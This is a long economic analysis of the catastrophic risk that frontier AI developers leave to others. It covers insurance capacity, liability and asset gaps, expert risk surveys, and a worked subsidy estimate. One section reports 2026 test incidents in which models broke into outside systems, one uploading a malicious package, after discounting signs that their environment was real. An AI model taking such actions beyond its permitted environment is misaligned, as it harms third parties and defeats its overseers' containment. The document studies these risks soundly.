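Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which is what they own minus what they owe, at about $1.1 trillion. A $100 billion payout would use about 9 percent of it and a $500 billion payout about 45 percent, so the industry could pay for some AI catastrophes. But the same surplus also backs the country's car, home and factory policies, under which Trout estimates insurers have promised a total of $30 trillion to $45 trillion. Insurers can promise so much more than they own because most policies pay nothing in any given year.

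An insurer can safely hold much less money than the total it insures only while losses are mostly independent. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, its payouts will exceed $200 million less than once in 600 years, so holding $200 million is fairly safe.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and fail together. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion, so the insurer needs $10 billion available to pay the claims. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that capital at risk, the premiums before expenses must total about $570 million instead of $105 million, and most of the difference is the risk load.

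Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Allen quotes, says that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". A faulty update to conventional software had a similar effect in 2024, when CrowdStrike's update crashed computers around the world. Frontier models are worse for insurers because companies in many unrelated industries depend on the same few systems, so covering more industries does not spread the risk as it usually would.

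Insurers also struggle to set a price. Allen cites an October 2025 study by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. Two of these failures concern the size of the largest possible loss and the fact that customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI. Past losses are a poor guide, since they range from C$812 in a case over Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

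### Are insurers really retreating?

Brokers were more optimistic about small AI losses. When Trout wrote, they expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen by then. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

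That market already exists on a small scale. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla AI and AIUC sell cover for AI failures, with limits of $25 million and $50 million per customer respectively. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about everyday losses, but their argument applies much less to catastrophes. A $50 million policy would cover 0.05% of the losses in the hypothetical blackout, and the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

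Allen worries mainly that companies will avoid AI if they cannot insure it, and proposes four remedies. The federal government would collect reports of AI incidents. Federal and state officials would review how broad the new exclusions should be. A federal backstop would pay part of the losses from an AI catastrophe. Licensed organisations would check AI systems against safety standards. Fathom, a nonprofit that funded Allen's report, developed the idea of licensing such organisations.

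Incident reports should help insurers price common failures, but few would involve catastrophes, so insurers would learn little from them about the largest losses. Businesses could at least learn what their policies cover from a review of exclusions. An industry report from July 2026, which Allen cites, estimates that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that neither mention the risk nor charge for it.

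The backstop is the only one of the four that would directly provide large sums to victims. Allen favours the layered design of the nuclear scheme. The July report suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with the government paying above that. The pool would make developers pay for more of the risk, but the government's layer would do so only if the government charged them for the cover. Allen writes that the backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred, but taxpayers would still bear the risk, as they do under the nuclear cap.

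Licensed checks could even widen the legal gap. Under an Ohio bill that Allen describes, courts would presume that a developer was not liable for the kinds of harm an approved organisation had checked for. Victims could overcome this only with strong evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the checkers. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks chose and paid credit rating agencies before 2008. Allen replies that the state would license the checkers and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but checkers would still want developers to hire them again.

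### How much could victims collect?

The ranges below are rough judgements about what victims could collect from each developer after a catastrophe.

- Anthropic could pay between $50 billion and $300 billion. At the low end, it has spent half of its $131 billion, other creditors take a quarter of what remains, and the rest of the business is worthless. At the high end, it has $200 billion in cash after the share sale, a buyer pays $150 billion for the business, and other creditors take $50 billion.
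- OpenAI could pay between $20 billion and $200 billion. The low figure assumes that a quarter of the money from March remains and that other creditors take a third of it. The high figure assumes that it still has about $120 billion and could sell its business for $100 billion, with other creditors taking $20 billion.
- Google could pay between $150 billion and $1 trillion if the company that owns the advertising business were liable. The low figure is little more than its cash. The high figure assumes that the advertising business survives and that investors still value it highly. If only a subsidiary with few assets were liable, victims might collect almost nothing.

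Insurance might add a few hundred million dollars to each range. Payments to victims from their own insurers, or from businesses that used the model, would not count here, because the developer would not be paying.

The next table shows the unpaid part of awards of different sizes, in billions of dollars.

| Award | Anthropic, low | Anthropic, high | OpenAI, low | OpenAI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
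| 25 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 500 | 450 | 200 | 480 | 300 |

In the invented blackout, negligence law would probably let victims claim only for the $25 billion of physical harm. Anthropic could pay all of that even at the low end of its range, so nearly all of the victims' uncompensated loss would come from the legal gap. The asset gap matters when physical harm reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, as it might after a biological attack. Estimating the subsidy requires the asset gap's value per year, which depends on how likely such catastrophes are.

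## How likely and how costly could an AI catastrophe be?

A developer with $131 billion in cash could pay for a $10 billion accident but not for a pandemic. Victims' losses in an average year therefore depend on how likely AI catastrophes of different sizes are. Single computer failures that did not involve AI have already cost billions of dollars, so economists have data on losses of that size. For losses of hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, from a breakdown of shared infrastructure or an engineered pandemic, they have insurers' scenarios and one recent pandemic, while for human extinction they have only people's opinions.

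### Losses in the billions

The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Frontier AI caused neither of these losses, so at least two losses of this scale have occurred without it in ten years. A developer's subsidy should include only the losses that its models add to those that would have happened anyway.

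The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in total losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes forecasts of how that figure will change, made by a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert expected it to be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The extra $24 billion under rapid progress would probably come from many separate frauds, which would make it an external cost of AI but not a catastrophic risk.

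### Losses in the trillions

Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system that would cost the world between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion in lost output over five years. Weighting the losses at three levels of severity by their probabilities gave an expected loss of $140 billion. Lloyd's says the probabilities cover the next five years, but it also calls the mildest case, at 3.32 percent, a "1 in 30-year" event, which would normally mean 3.3 percent every year. The expected loss could therefore be $28 billion or $140 billion a year.

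Lloyd's had little precedent for its cyberattack scenario. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes Lloyd's admitting that such attacks "have never been seen". The scenario also covers attacks with or without AI, so it is a better guide to the scale of the damage than to AI's contribution.

A pandemic could cost more. Lloyd's (2024) estimated that one would cause losses of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion over five years, with an expected loss of $396 billion, which implies a probability of about 3 percent. These figures measure lost output but leave out the value of the lives lost, a serious omission. Charles Jones (2025) reports in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that COVID-19 killed 1.3 million Americans and cost the United States nearly 4 percent of its annual output, or roughly $850 billion.

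American agencies price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, American deaths from COVID-19 cost $13 trillion, about fifteen times the lost economic output.

### How likely is a loss that large?

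The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 35 percent among the public. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies a roughly 15 percent chance of one by that year. A single airliner crash could meet the threshold of 50 deaths, so we can infer little from these estimates about the chance of $100 billion losses.

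Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a higher threshold for catastrophe, defining it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause such a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 percent on average, or 12 percent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

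Oddly, the event with the higher death toll got the higher probability. One explanation is that Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few pessimists can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Some experts may also have been thinking mainly of intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, which no liability claim would cover. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The probabilities also can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several of the 24 risks. Experts gave 18 of those risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so the total would be at least 180 percent.

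Pandemics are one of the few catastrophic risks with a yearly estimate of how much AI adds. In a separate survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025, the median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4 percent if strong safeguards were also in place. At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths cost $1 trillion, so the extra 1.2 percentage points add at least $12 billion a year in expected losses.

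### What the break-ins of 2026 add

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic examined four of its cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models their environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

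After these incidents, nobody can reasonably assume that a developer's containment always works, or that a model needs a criminal's help to enter a real company's systems. It is much harder to estimate the chance of a $10 billion loss. Suppose that ten incidents a year each did at least $1 million of damage. That count alone would not show how much rarer larger losses are. If losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, the chance of a $10 billion incident is about 0.1 percent a year. If they are about three times as rare, it is about 10 percent, and if they are 32 times as rare, it is 1 in 100,000.

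Without an accident model like the nuclear engineers', nobody can say how close these incidents came to a disaster. The models were carrying out hacking exercises people had assigned them, so the break-ins are better evidence of recklessness and poor containment than of AI systems that set out to cause mass harm. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). The report came out before the break-ins, but none of them clearly contradicts that finding.

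### Opinions about extinction

The largest survey on existential risk, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), received answers from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about 15 percent of those contacted. It also reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger debated it. The table compares their answers with more recent ones.

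| Who answered | When | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment, with no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | Median 10% |
| 655 AI researchers | 2023 | The same as the first, within 100 years | Median 5% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
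| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Published 2024 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| AI experts on the 2026 panel | May–June 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | September 2026 | Death of all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

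In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the researcher survey call its 5 percent figure robust because different versions of the question produced similar medians. But the median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice that for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question gave examples of other unlikely events.

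Estimates depend just as much on who is asked. At a Harvard event about AI risk, the audience gave an average answer of 50.5 percent before the discussion began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Developers' figures are also high. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk about a 20 percent chance of "doom". Some people use that word to mean extinction, and others to mean the collapse of civilisation. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10 to 20 percent in August 2026, and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

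Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that human extinction would be hard to bring about. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls survey estimates of its probability "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging hunches only produces another hunch. Shendruk is right that the estimates are not based on data about past extinctions, and that an expert's reputation is no substitute for such data. But leaving extinction out of an expected loss has the same effect as setting its probability at zero, which is also a hunch. The surveys are evidence that informed people disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, but poor evidence about who is right.

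### Why nobody can simply divide by years and companies

The researchers' 5 percent cannot validly be divided by 100 years or by five developers, so the resulting 0.01 percent a year is not a sound basis for charging each developer.

The main question put to researchers has no end date, so their answers can't be converted into an annual risk. Even questions with an end date give only an average, and the danger may change greatly from year to year. If AI progresses rapidly, the 2026 panel's median probabilities of a tenth of humanity dying are 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. That is about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and half as much afterwards. If progress is slow, the median for 2030 is 0.08 percent, or less than 0.02 percent a year. The risk that today's developers create could therefore vary more than tenfold, depending on how capable their next few models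 are.

Dividing by companies fails for a different reason, which is that their individual contributions need not add up to the total risk. Suppose two developers are both close to building a dangerous system, and either would build it alone. Stopping one leaves the danger unchanged, so each can say that it adds nothing, though together they create the whole risk. Suppose instead that the catastrophe would happen only because each was rushing to beat the other. Stopping either would then remove the whole risk, so the two contributions would add up to twice the total. An equal split hides this problem, and it also charges a careful developer as much as a reckless one.

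The estimate also depends on the choice of average. An expected loss uses the mean, and among researchers the mean was three times the median. If nine people say 1 percent and a tenth says 50 percent, the mean is 5.9 percent, mostly because of the tenth person, whose answer has no effect on the median of 1 percent.

### Jones's calculation

Jones asks how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk, and begins with the value that American agencies put on a life. Someone with a life worth $10 million, facing a 1 percent chance of death, should be willing to pay

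$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000

to remove that risk. This is more than a year's American output per person, about $85,000. Because the danger would arrive at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, and Jones concludes that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be justified.

That budget makes sense only if the money works. Jones's model therefore includes a term for effectiveness. If s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

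s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million equals about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious guess, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

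The fuller version of the model gives much higher spending figures. Its central case assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In the later working paper, Jones says more cautiously that spending 1 percent a year "can be justified" in most cases.

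Discounting has a limited effect on this result because the people at risk are already alive and the danger is near. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year and accounts for people having fewer years left to live when the danger arrives. Raising the discount rate to 5 percent in his equation lowers the central result from 15.8 percent to about 11 percent. The discount rate would matter far more if the calculation included distant generations, whom Jones leaves out. Adding as many future people as are alive today raises the result to 29.5 percent.

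Doubts about the effectiveness of safety spending weaken Jones's conclusion more. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing. The same is true in the central case if spending is one-fifth as effective as assumed, or if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of extinction, so Jones's conclusion depends on guesses about both effectiveness and risk.

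Another weak point is extrapolating from tiny risks to large ones. People who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not have $100,000 to spend on avoiding a 1 in 100 chance. Jones's full model partly accounts for this, since each extra dollar spent on reducing risk hurts more as consumption falls. He also compares the result with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He admits, however, that there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

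Jones calculates how much society should spend to reduce the risk, which differs from the subsidy to a developer. The subsidy depends on the expected loss that the developer leaves others to bear, whether or not anyone knows how to reduce that loss. Only the first step of his calculation, multiplying the risk by the value of the lives, applies to the subsidy.

### When rare losses dominate the average

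Losses have a heavy tail if their probability falls so slowly with size that the rarest events account for much of the average. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a loss above $1 billion, and that for any larger amount L

P(loss > L) = 0.01 × ($1 billion / L)^a

A smaller value of a means a heavier tail. The table gives the expected annual loss from these events under different limits on how large a loss can be. The higher limit, $80,000 trillion, is the value of 8 billion lives at $10 million each.

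| a | A loss ten times as large is | Limit of $1 trillion | Limit of $80,000 trillion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 times as rare | $29 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 1 | 10 times as rare | $79 million | $192 million | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 3 times as rare | $622 million | $179 billion | Infinite |

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman used heavy tails to question cost-benefit analysis of climate change. He argued that nobody knows how widely future outcomes might vary, so economists have to estimate the spread from limited data. Uncertainty about the spread raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. If consumption growth follows a normal distribution with an unknown spread, the forecast for it follows a Student t distribution, which has much heavier tails.

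Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about welfare, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption is e^y, an extra dollar is worth e^(−ηy), where η measures how quickly its value rises as people get poorer. The average of e^(−ηy) is finite if y follows a normal distribution but infinite if it follows a Student t. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to protect the future against ruin. Weitzman called it the "dismal theorem" and meant it mainly as a warning that the results of such analyses may depend on how economists treat the worst cases.

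William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. It would also require unlimited spending against any tiny risk of extinction, such as an asteroid strike, and nobody behaves that way. Robert Pindyck argued that an extra dollar cannot be infinitely valuable, even to someone with almost nothing. If its value has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one.

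These replies seem right that the expected loss is finite, since humanity has only so many lives and so much wealth to lose. But a finite estimate can still be useless. In the bottom row of the table, raising the limit from $1 trillion to the value of everyone alive multiplies the expected loss by almost 290, even though the evidence about actual accidents is the same.

### Reporting existential risk separately

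Adding extinction to an estimate of the AI subsidy would have the same effect. The next table multiplies the probabilities from four of the opinions above by $3,400 trillion, the value of 340 million American lives at $10 million each. It spreads each probability evenly over its period, despite the problems with that, and counts permanent disempowerment as death.

| Opinion | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
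|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.12% by 2100 | 0.0016% | $53 billion |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | $170 billion |
| AI researchers, 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | $1.7 trillion |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, 10% within ten years | 1% | $34 trillion |

Even the sceptics' figure is more than four times the $12 billion a year from the added risk of a pandemic with 100,000 deaths, and the highest figure exceeds the country's annual output. An estimate of the subsidy that combined the two kinds of risk would mostly reflect its author's opinion about extinction.

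No victim could collect compensation after an extinction, so stricter liability or more insurance could reduce the existential part only by making the catastrophe less likely. An estimate should therefore deduct a developer's payments only from the catastrophic losses, and list the existential loss separately with its assumed probability and value per life. Readers who agree with Shendruk can then ignore the existential figure and use the rest.

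## What does a worked estimate for a frontier developer look like?

Nobody appears to have published a dollar estimate of the catastrophic risk that a frontier AI developer imposes on other people, so the inputs below are illustrative. Some are based on Anthropic's finances to give the example a realistic scale, but the result is not an estimate for Anthropic or any other company. The example covers catastrophes after which courts still function and leaves out extinction.

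Some published work comes close to an estimate for a frontier developer. Faivre and Cen discuss taxes on AI's external costs, but they call the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe "inherently speculative" and put no price on it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones's model suggests that the United States should spend at least $310 billion a year on reducing AI risk, but that is a budget for a whole society.

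Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, calculate an "implicit subsidy", but it goes to customers. In their simulation, if an insurer charged every user of an AI agent the same premium, businesses using the agent for financial work would pay up to $55,000 too little per task, and low-risk customers would pay at least $17,000 too much. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that a leading developer might pay about $10 million a year for catastrophe cover. That guess reflects what developers already spend on safety and compliance, so it is a better guide to what they could afford than to the size of the risk.

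### Choosing the inputs

Suppose that in a given year a developer's models have a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion loss, a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion loss and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and that at most one of these catastrophes can happen. For comparison, Lawfare puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion.

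These probabilities are round numbers, and no evidence supports their exact values. They give an expected loss of $1.6 billion a year. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply that AI from all developers combined could add roughly $1 billion to $12 billion a year in expected losses from pandemic deaths alone, depending on safeguards. The example's total is therefore not absurd for one large company, though the forecasts can't confirm it.

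The developer has $150 billion in collectable resources. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an available credit line. Victims might be unable to collect some of that money. Lenders could refuse further credit after a catastrophe, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments falls due within the following year. But Anthropic has since raised more money by selling shares. The $150 billion figure is near the middle of the earlier range of $50 billion to $300 billion.

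Finally, assume that courts hold the developer liable for the whole loss in half of all catastrophes and for nothing in the other half. This assumption is more favorable to victims than the 6 to 45 percent suggested earlier for physical harm, and it does not account for the exclusion of purely financial losses.

### The calculation

For each catastrophe, the developer expects to pay

p × q × min(L, R)

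where p is the catastrophe's probability, q is the chance that a court holds the developer liable, L is the loss and R is the developer's collectable resources. The term min(L, R) means whichever of the loss and the resources is smaller.

A 0.1 percent annual chance of a $500 billion loss has an expected cost of $500 million a year. The developer would legally owe half of that expected cost, or $250 million, so the legal gap is the other $250 million. But it could pay only $150 billion of a $500 billion award, or 30 percent. It therefore expects to pay 30 percent of the $250 million it owes, or $75 million, which leaves an asset gap of $175 million. The table repeats these steps for each loss.

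| Millions of dollars per year | $10 billion loss | $500 billion loss | $10 trillion loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.11% |
| Expected loss | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Legal gap | 50 | 250 | 500 | 800 |
| Legally owed | 50 | 250 | 500 | 800 |
| Expected payment | 50 | 75 | 7.5 | 132.5 |
| Asset gap | 0 | 175 | 492.5 | 667.5 |
| Subsidy (both gaps) | 50 | 425 | 992.5 | 1,467.5 |

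The developer expects to pay about 8 percent of the harm, and the subsidy is the remaining $1.47 billion a year.

### How large is that for an AI company?

The subsidy in the example, $367 million a quarter, would be 2.2 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion. It would also be smaller than the effect of an ordinary change in prices. EconoTimes reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced the company's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. A developer of this size could probably pay such a charge without much trouble.

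If the $10 trillion loss has a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the expected loss rises to $10.6 billion. The developer expects to pay only $200 million of that, so the subsidy grows to $10.4 billion, or 15 percent of revenue. That is more than Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the third quarter, which annualizes to roughly $9.9 billion. Adjusted income leaves out share-based pay and some charitable charges. Counting those costs, the company made an operating loss that quarter.

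Revenue is also an unstable baseline for measuring the subsidy. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in a single quarter. The subsidy would have fallen as a share of revenue that quarter if the risk had stayed the same, and risen if more capable models had made the risk grow faster than sales.

### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

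| Change | Subsidy, millions of dollars per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1,468 |
| 6% chance of liability | 1,584 |
| Certain liability | 1,335 |
| $50 billion in resources | 1,523 |
| $300 billion in resources | 1,385 |
| $10 billion loss ten times as likely | 1,918 |
| $500 billion loss ten times as likely | 5,293 |
| $10 trillion loss ten times as likely | 10,400 |
| $10 trillion loss one-tenth as likely | 574 |

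The legal and accounting questions affect the subsidy much less than the probability of the worst catastrophe does. Even if liability were certain, a developer with $150 billion would expect to pay only $265 million of the $1.6 billion, so legal uncertainty can change the subsidy by at most that amount.

The example also assumes a heavy tail. A $500 billion loss is 50 times as large as a $10 billion loss but only ten times as rare. Suppose instead that losses ten times as large were always 32 times as rare, as in the lightest tail compared earlier. The chance of a $10 billion loss would still be 1 percent, but the chance of a $500 billion loss would fall to about 1 in 35,000 and the chance of a $10 trillion loss to about 1 in 3.2 million. The subsidy would be only $65 million. Evidence from past accidents doesn't rule out either pattern. The highest estimate here is 160 times the lowest,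 and estimates of the nuclear subsidy still differed by at least that much after economists had corrected the mistakes in them.

Experts' estimates can have heavy tails too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks. In a ransomware scenario, the mean risk implied by human experts' answers was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. The study warns against reading its results as forecasts.

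### Which reform would close which gap?

Two kinds of reform could make developers pay more. Stricter law could make liability certain, and insurance or a shared fund could increase the money available to victims. The table shows the subsidy with certain liability, with $1 trillion in resources and with both.

| Millions of dollars per year | Original example | Certain liability | $1 trillion in resources | Both |
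|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion loss | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| $500 billion loss | 425 | 350 | 250 | 0 |
| $10 trillion loss | 992.5 | 985 | 950 | 900 |
| Total | 1,467.5 | 1,335 | 1,250 | 900 |

For the $10 billion loss, changing the law is enough, because the developer already has the money. The $500 billion loss needs both reforms, because making liability certain would, on its own, mostly produce awards the developer couldn't pay, and extra money alone would do nothing for victims who lost in court. Together the reforms cut the total subsidy by $567.5 million, compared with $350 million for the sum of their separate effects.

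Neither reform does much about the $10 trillion loss. Halving its probability would reduce the subsidy by $496 million, almost as much as both reforms combined would. If the largest losses are anywhere near as likely as the example assumes, preventing them is worth more than arranging to pay for them.

A trillion dollars is also far more than a developer could readily pay, since victims can't collect a company's market value. That value can fall quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading, about $260 billion more than at the close. Even $20 billion of commercial insurance would reduce the subsidy in the original example by only $11 million a year.

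### How much of the risk belongs to the developer?

The calculation takes for granted that the developer's models cause the whole expected loss, although some attacks would happen without AI.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a scenario's risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. If the yearly chance of a $500 billion cyberattack is 0.04 percent without AI and 0.14 percent with it, only the extra 0.1 percentage points belong in the worked estimate. The method works less well for an AI system that escapes human control, because that scenario can't happen without AI.

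The average risk from a developer's models can also differ from the risk its next model adds. Suppose four existing models together add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a $500 billion loss, and a fifth would add another 0.1. The average for the five is 0.04 points, or $200 million a year in expected losses, but the fifth model adds $500 million a year. The company's total subsidy should include all five models, but a charge meant to influence the decision to release the fifth should be based on the $500 million.

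The estimate also depends on how much of the harm is attributed to users and attackers. Xu and colleagues multiply each expected claim by a factor for how far the AI agent's own actions caused the loss, similar to how courts divide fault. If a court that found the developer liable assigned it 30 percent of the fault, the developer would expect to pay $97.5 million a year instead of $132.5 million. Its subsidy would be $382.5 million if the estimate counted only 30 percent of the harm, and about $1.5 billion if it counted all the harm.

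The larger figure better measures what the public bears, because victims are left with the attacker's share of the damages when the attacker can't pay. The smaller figure may be a fairer amount to charge the developer. But the developer's share of the fault is a poor guide to how much safety work is worth doing. If either better safeguards on the model or better security at the power company would have stopped an attack, each could have prevented all of the damage, however a jury divided the fault.

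### What if rivals would build it anyway?

A developer might argue that most of the risk would exist without it, because customers and attackers would use a competitor's model. Suppose that is true of 80 percent of the risk in the example, and that the competitors have the same resources and legal position. The developer's contribution is then the other 20 percent, which is the difference between the risk with the developer and the risk without it.

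| Millions of dollars per year | With the developer | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1,600 | 1,280 | 320 |
| Expected payments | 132.5 | 106 | 26.5 |
| Subsidy | 1,467.5 | 1,174 | 293.5 |

On this view the subsidy falls by four-fifths, to about $294 million. But every competitor can make the same argument. With five identical developers, the total subsidy is $7.3 billion, but their separate contributions add up to only $1.5 billion, so the other $5.9 billion would not be assigned to any of them.

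A reader commenting on *Data Taxation*, an online proposal for slowing AI progress, explains why a carbon tax avoids most of this difficulty. A thousand motorists cause about a thousand times as much harm as one, so each can pay for their own emissions. With AI, the first company to reach a new level of capability may add much more risk than the companies that follow it. Charging them all equally would then undercharge the leader and overcharge the others.

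The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages a company's contribution over every order in which the companies could have arrived. Five identical developers would each get a share of $1.47 billion, as in the original example. For real developers, an economist would need to estimate the risk from all 31 combinations of the five, which is well beyond what anyone can do today.

Accounting for rivals can also raise the estimate. If the developer's releases push its four competitors to hurry, and this makes each of them 5 percent riskier, the developer adds another $294 million of unpaid expected harm, which doubles its contribution to $587 million.

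The right figure depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to stop work alone should use the smaller contribution, which accounts for how its rivals would respond. A government deciding whether to charge every developer should use the industry's total, because the argument that someone else would have done the work doesn't apply to the industry as a whole. Rivals abroad are a harder case, because a national charge might move some of the risk to companies that don't pay it.

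### Should benefits reduce the total?

If AI gives people outside the transaction benefits worth even 5 percent of the developer's revenue, those benefits come to $3.4 billion a year. Subtracting the subsidy's $1.5 billion cost would leave a net gain of about $1.9 billion.

As with the utility's inspections, though, these benefits affect the value of a precaution only if the precaution delays or restricts the product, so the estimate should report them separately.

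### Should the estimate include an insurer's risk load?

The $1.47 billion is an average loss, and no private investor would cover the risk for that price. AI Frontiers discusses catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors in past bonds have received their expected loss plus roughly two to five times that amount. For AI, the article suggests adding four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is so uncertain. At those rates, private cover for the risk in this example would cost $7.3 billion to $10.3 billion a year.

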